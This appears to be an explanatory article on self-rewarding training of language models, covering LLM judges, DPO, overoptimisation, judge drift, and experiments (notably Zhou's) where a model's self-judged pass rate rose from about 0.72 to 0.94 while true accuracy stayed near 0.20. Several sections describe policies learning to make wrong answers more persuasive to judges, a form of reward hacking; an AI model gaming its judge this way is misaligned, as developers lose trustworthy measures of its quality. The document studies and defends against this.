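# Safeguards against drift in self-rewarding training

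## How self-rewarding training works and what can drift

Self-rewarding training is a method for improving a large language model by having it answer a set of prompts, grade its own answers and then train on the grades. This cycle repeats, and each pass is called a round. The model acts as both the *policy*, which writes the answers, and the *judge*, which scores or ranks them. These judgments determine which kinds of answer the next stretch of training encourages.

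Self-rewarding training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well on it. Collecting the comparisons is slow and expensive, and the frozen reward model doesn't improve as the language model does. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) proposed using one model to both write and grade answers, so that its grading might improve along with its writing.

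Large developers have since taken up the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, describes a policy network that also serves as the judge on tasks that simple rules or test cases cannot check, and that relies on only a small set of human annotations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that ranks its own answers against written rubrics, while engineers keep updating the judge on problems with checkable solutions.

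If all the grading happens inside the training loop, no one outside it corrects grading errors, and training can carry those errors from one round into the next.

### A language model as judge

A judge of this kind is an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains the question, the answer, the criteria and a request for a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of this practice, known as LLM-as-a-Judge. It describes three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. The judge changes every round in self-rewarding training,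 and Zheng and colleagues wrote that single scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes.

They also found systematic errors. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. To test for a bias towards length, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Newer models still show this bias, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that its strength varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may not work on another's.

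Two more of Zheng and colleagues' findings bear on a model that grades itself. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, though the researchers thought they had too little data to establish self-preference. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes every answer, so a general preference for its own style would cancel out. The bias that matters is a tendency to overrate particular habits of its own. GPT-4 also accepted wrong math answers in 14 of 20 trials. It could make this mistake even on a problem it solved when asked directly, because the answers it was grading misled it. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the failures to 3.

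### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A score has to become a training signal somehow. The loop of Yuan and colleagues does this with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the training method that uses them, known as DPO. It dispenses with the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly to reduce this loss:

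$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of these pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally the policy before training. $\Delta(y)$ is therefore positive if training has made answer $y$ more probable and negative if less probable. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the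 reference model.

The formula is based on two ideas. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' hidden rewards. The second is the RLHF objective, which combines a high reward with a penalty for the policy's distance from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the policy $\pi^*$ that best meets this objective, an answer's reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, which leaves the difference inside the brackets.

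Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss on a pair is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference becomes $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)\approx 0.14$ and the loss falls to about 0.63.

This loss uses only the order of the two answers, not the judge's scores. A pair whose scores differ by a tenth of a point therefore gets the same label as a pair whose scores differ by three points, and a pair in the wrong order trains the policy to favor the worse answer. DPO also gives extra weight to pairs whose labels contradict the ranking implied by the policy's own probabilities, which helps training when the labels are correct but harms it when they are wrong.

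Rafailov and colleagues wanted the pull towards the reference because it keeps the policy to the kinds of answer on which the reward estimate is still accurate. Repeated rounds of training can weaken this pull. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) run DPO in rounds and reset the reference each time to the previous round's model. $\beta$ then restrains how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total over many rounds.

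### The loop of Yuan and colleagues

The experiment began with Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts and answers that people had written and ranked. The researchers taught the model to follow instructions using 3,200 of these prompts, each paired with a top-ranked answer.

The model learned to judge from a second, smaller set. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written verdicts, so a copy of the model fine-tuned on the 3,200 examples wrote verdicts with scores out of five. The researchers kept a verdict only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also threw away some of the examples with a score of 4 because that score was so common. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing. Ordinary supervised training on both sets produced the model they call M1.

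From there a round runs as follows.

1. A separate model that never changes, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average of the three becomes its score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
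5. DPO on the resulting pairs turns the current model into the next.

Under the judging prompt, the model awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total. With this prompt, the model trained only on the 3,200 instruction examples ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people had, compared with 26.6% when it used another five-point prompt that described each grade as a separate category.

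M2 was trained on 3,964 pairs built from M1's grades, and M3 on 6,942 pairs built from M2's grades. The paper's three iterations include M1, which came from supervised training on the seed data, so the evidence covers only two rounds in which the model learned from its own grades.

### What rose, and what fell

Yuan and colleagues measured each model on general benchmarks and tested its judging on the 541 held-out examples. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo and counts the wins. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. The other benchmarks in the table have fixed correct answers.

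| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
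| MMLU (multi-subject knowledge) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds, and the judge also seemed to improve, which became the paper's best-known result. The researchers had added no new judging examples after M1, and they guessed that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instruction to grade better. But most of the judge's improvement came earlier, from the examples filtered by human rankings. Before it saw any judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Those examples raised agreement to 78.7%, a gain of 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-rewarding training added 3.0 points.

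In this test, the judge graded answers that people had written and ranked. In the training loop, it grades four new answers from the current model, and by the second round those were about 40% longer than M1's. The judge's agreement with human rankings could hold steady or improve on the fixed human set while getting worse on the model's own new answers, and the table would not show the decline. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a gain in agreement with human rankings that later rounds did not sustain, probably because the model's answers had moved away from the human ones.

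A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not reliably predict how well it works as a trainer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained against two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge, one with extra training in judging and one off the shelf. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained against the specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 on an independent "gold" scale. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained against the off-the-shelf judge. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy with the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout. A separate test in the paper, on successive versions of one judge, illustrated that the version most accurate on fixed answers need not be the best one to train against.

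The plainest warning sign in the table is length. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that this might account for part of the improvement, since GPT-4 did the comparing and language-model judges tend to favour longer text. They ran a small human check. Three of the authors, without knowing which model had written what, compared each model's answers with a baseline's on 50 prompts, and the later models won more often. So the improvement was visible to people too. It does not separate better answers from longer ones, because people may reward length as well: Chen and colleagues trace the bias to human preference labels, and say that repeated rounds compound it, because each round reinforces the long answers that won the round before. (They subtract a length penalty from the reward for that reason.)

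The falls on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K are smaller and can be partly explained. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts had little to do with these tests and that RLHF is known to lower some benchmark scores. On ARC-Challenge, the model does not write an answer; the evaluators take the option it gives the highest probability, which is very different from what the loop trains. GSM8K does require written answers, and M3 scored 2.6 points lower there than M1, although still slightly above the original Llama 2. The loop therefore did not improve the model across the board, even though GPT-4 rated its responses more highly.

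The self-rewarding loop also relied on outside checks. Human rankings were used to filter the judging examples. A fixed model wrote the prompts, so the policy could not shift them towards questions on which it could easily earn high scores from itself. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2, a model from a different company, compared the latest answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and these comparisons determined when to stop training. Repeating the experiment without these checks would be riskier. Claude 2 may have offered little protection against drift towards longer answers, given its predecessor's results on the padded lists, but nobody has published that test for Claude 2 in this loop.

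### Overoptimisation, judge drift and loss of signal

*Overoptimisation* is the movement of the policy towards answers that the judge scores too highly. It needs no change in the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models, which stayed fixed. The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. When the optimisation consisted of taking the best of $n$ sampled answers, the gold score followed

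$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and all optimisation beyond that point does harm. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was $d\,(a-b\log d)$, which also turns down eventually.

By this measure, taking the best of four answers changes the policy little, with a KL divergence of $\log 4-\tfrac{3}{4}\approx 0.64$, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000. But each round of a self-rewarding loop starts from where the last one ended, and DPO can move the policy further than selection alone would. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, an explicit penalty on distance from the original policy helped no more than stopping early would have, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Doing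 without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall in direct policy optimisation. That paper uses "overoptimisation" only for the stretch past the peak, where a higher judge score means lower true quality, but the judge's score can overstate the gain well before then.

Suppose a judge scores each answer by its true quality plus 0.2 points for every 100 words. One answer has a true quality of 3.8 and runs to 400 words, so it scores 3.8 + 0.8 = 4.6. Another has a true quality of 4.0 and runs to 200 words, so it scores 4.0 + 0.4 = 4.4. The judge ranks the weaker answer higher, DPO trains on the pair in the wrong order, and the next policy learns to write longer answers. If that policy writes only answers like the 400-word one, the average score rises from 4.5 to 4.6 while average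 quality falls from 3.9 to 3.8.

Averaging three grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, would not help here, because all three would include the same bonus. Averaging reduces random error, which is less harmful. Gao and colleagues show that if the judge's error were independent, bell-shaped noise, selecting for high scores would still raise true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. If the noise varied as much as true quality, half of an apparent advantage would be real. Such noise cannot make quality fall as scores rise, so the fall they observed must come from another kind of error, such as a consistent reward for a feature that has little to do with quality.

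*Judge drift* is a fall in the judge's agreement with true quality as the judge itself changes. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge and policy share the same weights, so training the model to write differently also changes how it grades, for better or worse. With the same length bonus of 0.2 points per 100 words, an answer of quality 4.0 and 200 words beats one of quality 3.7 and 300 words, 4.4 to 4.3. If a few rounds of training on long chosen answers double the bonus to 0.4, the worse answer wins, 4.9 to 4.8. This reversal can happen even if the policy produces no new kind of answer.

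*Loss of signal* occurs when scores or pairs become too alike to distinguish better answers from worse ones. For example, a judge that adds 0.2 points per 100 words and caps scores at five gives full marks to both a 600-word answer of quality 3.8 and a 500-word answer of quality 4.0, and the tie yields no pair. Yuan and colleagues saw this problem when they repeated their experiment without the 1,630 judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the right format, and when it did, the scores typically converged to 4. From the same number of prompts, they collected only 541 pairs for the first round and 429 for the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run. The resulting models still beat the supervised baseline but performed far worse than M2 and M3.

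This kind of failure is visible in the loop's own records, because ties multiply and the supply of pairs shrinks, but overoptimisation and judge drift can't be detected from the average score. An answer's score is $S=Q+E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the judge's error. The loop records only $S$, so its records can't show whether a rise in $S$ comes from better answers, from a policy that has moved to answers with a large $E$, or from a judge whose $E$ has grown. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the self-judged pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20.

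Checking a judge's decisions against known answers may not show why its errors are increasing. *RLSR* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that graded its own solutions to simple integrals with known answers. Over time, the judge marked a larger share of the wrong solutions as correct, although the model kept getting better at integration. Correct solutions in the wrong format may have inflated the count. The increase could mean that the judge had become laxer or that the mistakes had become more persuasive. To tell which, researchers would need to have successive versions of the judge grade the same old solutions, so that any change must come from the judge. They would also need to have one unchanged judge grade solutions from successive policies, so that any change must come from the solutions.

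## A self-judge checked against exact answers

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) distinguishes better answers from overrated ones by running self-rewarding training on problems with known answers. Zhou withholds those answers from the policy, the judge and the training signal, and uses them only to count how often the judge was right.

### Design of the experiment

Most of the runs use Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, and GSM8K, a set of math problems with single-number answers. As the policy, the model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. As the judge, it is given a question and one answer, with no reference solution, and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more is a pass. When the judge passes one answer to a question and fails another, the two form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs for at most 96 steps.

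Zhou then runs the policy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, which are not used in training, and compares each final answer with the answer key by exact match. The key has some mistakes, but *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) puts the share of faulty GSM8K items at about 5%, far too few to explain what Zhou found.

### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Across three runs with different random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20.

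The gap $G$ between the two can be broken down as follows:

$$G = p - a = f\,(1-a) - (1-t)\,a$$

Here $p$ is the judge's pass rate, $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes (its false-positive rate), and $t$ is the share of right answers that it passes. The formula's last term can only shrink the gap, so $f$ must be at least $G/(1-a)$. The judge therefore passed at least 64% of wrong answers before training and at least 92% after it. Even before training, at least seven in ten of the answers it passed were wrong, so wrong answers probably made up much of the "chosen" side of the preference pairs too.

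Zhou also ran the loop with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the inflation did not appear, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation. But the small gain means the policy could learn little from this loop even with perfect grading, so the flat accuracy in the self-judged run is weak evidence about how self-judging affects learning in general. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which also had a model evaluate itself, accuracy first climbed and then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

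A single DPO update seems to account for all of the inflation, because Zhou's audits compare the untrained model with the model at the next iteration. Zhou extended the main run to five iterations, again with three seeds, but the runs that test defences stop after two. A longer run of this kind should also begin to lose its training signal, because a question yields no pair if all four answers pass. If the four verdicts were independent, that would happen on about 26% of questions at a pass rate of 0.716 and on about 77% at 0.938.

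Larger models also drifted. Zhou repeated the run with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging its own answers, and audited them on a slightly easier subset of 128 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers passed before | Pass rate after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
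| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.531 |

### Why accuracy was so low

An accuracy of 0.20 is surprisingly low for Qwen3-4B, which solves 93% of these problems when it works them out as a judge. The answer format is responsible. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or reply at once (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), and Zhou switched the reasoning mode off. The policy also had to return only a JSON object, which is structured text with named fields, and the prompt listed the field for the final answer before the field for the working. If the model fills them in that order, it has to state its answer before doing any working.

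*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) had already found this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo. On one test, every JSON response put the answer before the reasons, so the model guessed instead of solving the problem step by step. JSON by itself lowers scores much less. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models a JSON template with the steps ahead of the answer, and their GSM8K scores stayed within 4 points of their scores in free text. On harder mathematics, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call and in practice wrote no reasoning first.

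The format matters because the gap can never exceed $1-a$. This bound holds for any judge, since a pass rate can't go above 1, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. A policy that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of 0.80. If the same model reasoned first and got 93% right, the gap could be no larger than 0.07. Most of the gap was therefore possible only because the format handicapped the model. Zhou responds that the danger lies with policies working at the edge of their ability, where accuracy is low anyway, and that the format is an easy way to put a small model in that position.

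A later experiment suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the handicap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies that wrote out their working on GSM8K and started at accuracies of 0.33 and 0.61. Separate, fixed judges supplied the reward. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 in 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy when Wang used the same recipe but rewarded correct answers. With the judges' rewards, no pairing of policy and judge gained more than 0.04 on average at any point. These judges gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning, so a judge that reasons first might do better.

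### A weakness that other judges share

To find out whether the judge had become more lenient or the answers more persuasive, Zhou had unchanged models from other developers grade the Qwen policy's wrong answers from before and after training. Llama-3.1-8B passed 48% of those from before training and 57% of those from after. For Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose from 76% to 92%. The answers had therefore become more persuasive, which is overoptimisation, though the Qwen judge may also have become more lenient.

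After training, 581 wrong answers got past all three of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot and argues that a judge shown a finished answer scores how plausible it seems, and that wrong answers that seem plausible to one model tend to seem plausible to others. Zheng and colleagues had seen GPT-4 misled in this way on problems it could solve by itself. Self-rewarding training then reinforces whatever makes wrong answers seem plausible.

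A loop's risk of drift depends partly on the policy and judge it starts with. If the judge passes nearly all right answers, the formula above reduces to $G\approx f(1-a)$, so the gap is large when the policy is often wrong and the judge often passes its wrong answers. Zhou's risk score is based on $f$, the share of wrong answers the judge passes, measured before training. This rate was 0.65 for Qwen3-4B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B, and in a partial replication with Llama as the policy, the pass rate and accuracy diverged less, as the score predicted. But Llama passed 48% of Qwen's wrong answers, so the rate has to be measured separately for each pairing of policy and judge.

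Wang tried the risk score on eight such pairings. The score ranked them in nearly the same order as how deeply each judge was eventually fooled, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for the starting false-positive rate alone was 0.71. This is some evidence from outside Zhou's own experiments, though eight pairings is a small sample and they share policies and judges.

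Results also vary by chance from run to run. When Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed roughly flat in all five. A single run with no rise in pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a loop is safe.

### The defences Zhou tried

Zhou tested several defences on the Qwen3-4B policy. Some only regraded answers from a policy that had already trained against its own judge. Others replaced the reward during training, which is a harder test because the policy can adapt to the new judge.

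| Defence | How Zhou used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure | Regrading, 128 problems | Passed 71.9% of wrong answers |
| Use a larger judge from the same family (Qwen3-14B) | Regrading | Passed 77% of wrong answers |
| Use a judge from another family (Llama) | Training reward | Gap of 0.40 after training |
| Require a pass from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges | Regrading, full test set | Passed 55% of wrong answers in one seed, 65% on average over three |
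| Require a pass from all three | Training reward | Wrong answers passed rose from 41.2% to 73.3% |
| Make the judge write its own answer before comparing | Regrading, 128 problems | Passed 1.2% of wrong answers |
| Have the judge solve the problem without seeing the answer | Regrading, full test set | Passed 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones |
| Have the judge solve the problem without seeing the answer | Training reward, 128 problems | Passed none of about 380 wrong answers |

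The first five failed to different degrees. With the ordinary prompt, the judge passed about 89% of wrong answers on the 128-problem subset after training, so telling it to solve the problem helped somewhat. The gap of 0.40 under the Llama judge is also smaller than the 0.61 that Qwen3-4B reached on its own judgments, although Llama passed fewer of Qwen's wrong answers from the start. Requiring three passes did worst as a training reward. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training went from passing 56% of the policy's wrong answers to passing 85%, while accuracy did not change.

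Zhou explains these failures with a short proof. If each judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it is, then so is any rule for combining their verdicts, including a unanimous vote, provided that an extra pass never counts against an answer. Training can keep making wrong answers more plausible until every judge passes them. No fixed pass threshold that Zhou tried separated the persuasive wrong answers from the right ones.

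The remaining defences require the judge to commit to its own answer, and the policy's answer passes only if the two match. A wrong answer can then pass only when the judge has made the same mistake, so a judge that solves 93% of problems independently should pass no more than 7% of wrong answers. The judge that Zhou only told to solve the problem passed ten times as many, which suggests that it was still relying on the answer it was shown. Committing first worked even when the judge could see the policy's answer. It also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which passed 3.5% of wrong answers. In an earlier paper, *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges also used their own answers as references.

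These results are striking, but the set-up favours the defence. A judge that solves each problem first in effect writes its own answer key, and here the key was 93% right while the policy was 20% right. That gap exists because Zhou handicapped the policy; in an ordinary loop, the model could give the better answer itself. Training on the judge's solutions did not raise accuracy, so the defence kept the score reliable but did not improve the policy.

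In the test on Gemma, the policy no longer judged itself, because Zhou used Qwen3-4B to solve the problems. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5% in all three runs, but one seed had shown no inflation under the ordinary judge either. The solver could also reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces), compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

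### Code, and judges that get the answer wrong

Zhou's code test removes the awkward answer format. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and the judge chose among them. Hidden unit tests replaced the answer key. Zhou did no training, but having the judge choose puts the same kind of pressure on it as training does, only more weakly.

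When the model judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program to choose from to 0.588 with sixteen. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. So the blind spot shows up in work the model has reasoned through. However, the judging prompt's wording had a large effect. A strict prompt made Llama-3.1-8B reject almost everything, while a more lenient one produced a gap of 0.722 on the same programs.

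Committing first helped less here. It cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 with a Qwen3-8B judge, and the result with a 14B judge was about the same (0.225). With the 1.7B judge, it raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python functions, and a search repeatedly kept the versions that scored best on some visible tests and on the verdict of Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests. On an interval-merging task, the count was 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another, but it fell to zero when the judge had to solve the task first. On a duration-parsing task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the count rose from 37 and 41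 to 50 and 75 when it had to solve the task first.

Even the success was partly luck, since Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts in a separate check. That check costs pennies, and Gozel recommends running it before relying on the defence. The study is small, with four tasks, two of which Sonnet 5 solved too easily for any gap to appear. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The study's survey of popular evaluation software is easier to verify. Of 24 standard judge configurations, none required the judge to commit to an answer first, and nine included an instruction to work through the problem, which Zhou had found ineffective.

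### How far this carries over to open-ended tasks

Self-rewarding training is most useful for tasks such as advice or essays, which have no answer key. As in Zhou's experiment, the judge is given a finished answer and nothing to compare it with. If it scores arithmetic by how plausible the answer looks, even though it could check every step, it is unlikely to do better on an essay, where it can check less.

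The size of the effect does not carry over to open-ended tasks such as essay writing. A gap of 0.74 depends on a policy that is wrong four times out of five and a judge that gives a pass or a fail. An essay is rarely just right or wrong, and a judge's taste in essays may overlap a good deal with what readers want. In that case, training towards plausible answers could improve them for a while. Human raters in the study by Yuan and colleagues did prefer the later models. But Zhou shows that a self-judge's pass rate can rise steeply without the answers improving, so a rising score on an open-ended task needs some other check before anyone treats it as progress.

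The defence that worked applies to fewer kinds of task than the problem does, because it needs a final answer that two solvers can both reach and a program can compare. Two good essays on the same question won't match, so a judge that accepted only its own version would reject good work. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a written rubric or a set of tests before seeing the answer, but leaves this for future work.

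There are other ways to bring in outside evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, true answers on just 1% of prompts were enough to prevent the late collapse, although somebody still has to know those answers. Zhou also points to debate, in which a second model argues against the first in front of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy stayed at its peak with debate, but fell as the reward rose when the model trained without an opponent. Debate is a more natural candidate for open-ended work because the judge doesn't need an answer of its own.

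## Meta-judging, in which the model grades its own judgments

In meta-judging, the model in a self-rewarding loop writes answers, grades them, and then compares its own judgments with one another. Training pushes it towards the kind of judgment it preferred. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) proposed this because the loop of Yuan and colleagues trains the model to write better answers, while any improvement in its grading is incidental. The paper argues that if the judge doesn't improve, the policy will either stop improving or learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

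"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and taught it to grade using the human-ranked examples from Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The method needs no further human data. Training ran for four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts that Llama 2-Chat 70B had written.

### From eleven judgments to one preference pair

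In each round, the model writes seven answers to every prompt and grades each answer eleven times on Yuan and colleagues' five-point rubric. That comes to about 385,000 judgments per round. The average scores determine the preference pairs for the policy, and a rule favours shorter answers when scores are close.

The judge gets its own preference pairs, each consisting of two judgments of the same answer:

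1. For each prompt, the researchers pick the answer whose eleven scores have the highest variance, because the judge is least certain about it.
2. The model, now acting as meta-judge, reads the prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments. It explains which judgment applies the rubric more accurately and names a winner.
3. It does this for every pair of judgments, in both orders. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so a single answer can take 110 comparisons.
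4. The researchers convert the results into a rating for each judgment. The highest-rated judgment becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one.
5. They drop the pair if the chosen judgment is too long, because the meta-judge also turned out to prefer longer judgments.
6. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgments together.

The ratings in step 4 correct for the order in which the two judgments appear. Let $W_1$ be the number of comparisons won by whichever judgment came first and $W_2$ the number won by whichever came second. A win in first position counts for $\omega_1=W_2/(W_1+W_2)$ and a win in second position for $\omega_2=W_1/(W_1+W_2)$. If the first judgment wins 60% of the time, a win in first position counts for 0.4 and a win in second position for 0.6.

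Judgment $m$ earns a credit $B_{mn}$ against judgment $n$, which is $\omega_1$ if it wins when placed first, plus $\omega_2$ if it wins when placed second. The ratings $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to judgments instead of answers. Wu and colleagues call the results Elo scores, after the chess rating system.

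If the meta-judge picks $m$ over $n$ in both orders, $m$ scores 0.4 for winning in first position plus 0.6 for winning in second, a total of 1, and $n$ scores 0. If the meta-judge picks whichever comes first, each scores 0.4 and they tie. Asking in both orders therefore stops position from deciding a pair, even without the weights. The weights only reduce the influence of split verdicts that match the meta-judge's usual position bias.

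### Results after four rounds

Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary self-rewarding training that used the same length rule. On AlpacaEval 2 they report the length-controlled win rate, which is statistically corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of harder questions. The first row of the table shows the model after it had learned to grade but before the first round.

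| | Length-controlled win rate, self-rewarding | Length-controlled win rate, with meta-judge | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

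The original Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.92%, so the full method added 16.5 points. Self-rewarding training without the meta-judge added 12.6 points. The final result was also slightly higher than the 38.77% of SPPO, a similar iterative method that relies on a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data.

The remaining 4-point lead is hard to attribute entirely to the meta-judge. The lead was only 0.6 points after round 3 and grew to 4 in round 4, yet the researchers had stopped training on pairs of judgments after round 2. The length rule also differed in strength between the two runs in round 4. A better judge could still help in later rounds by supplying better pairs for the policy, but these runs can't separate that effect from the others.

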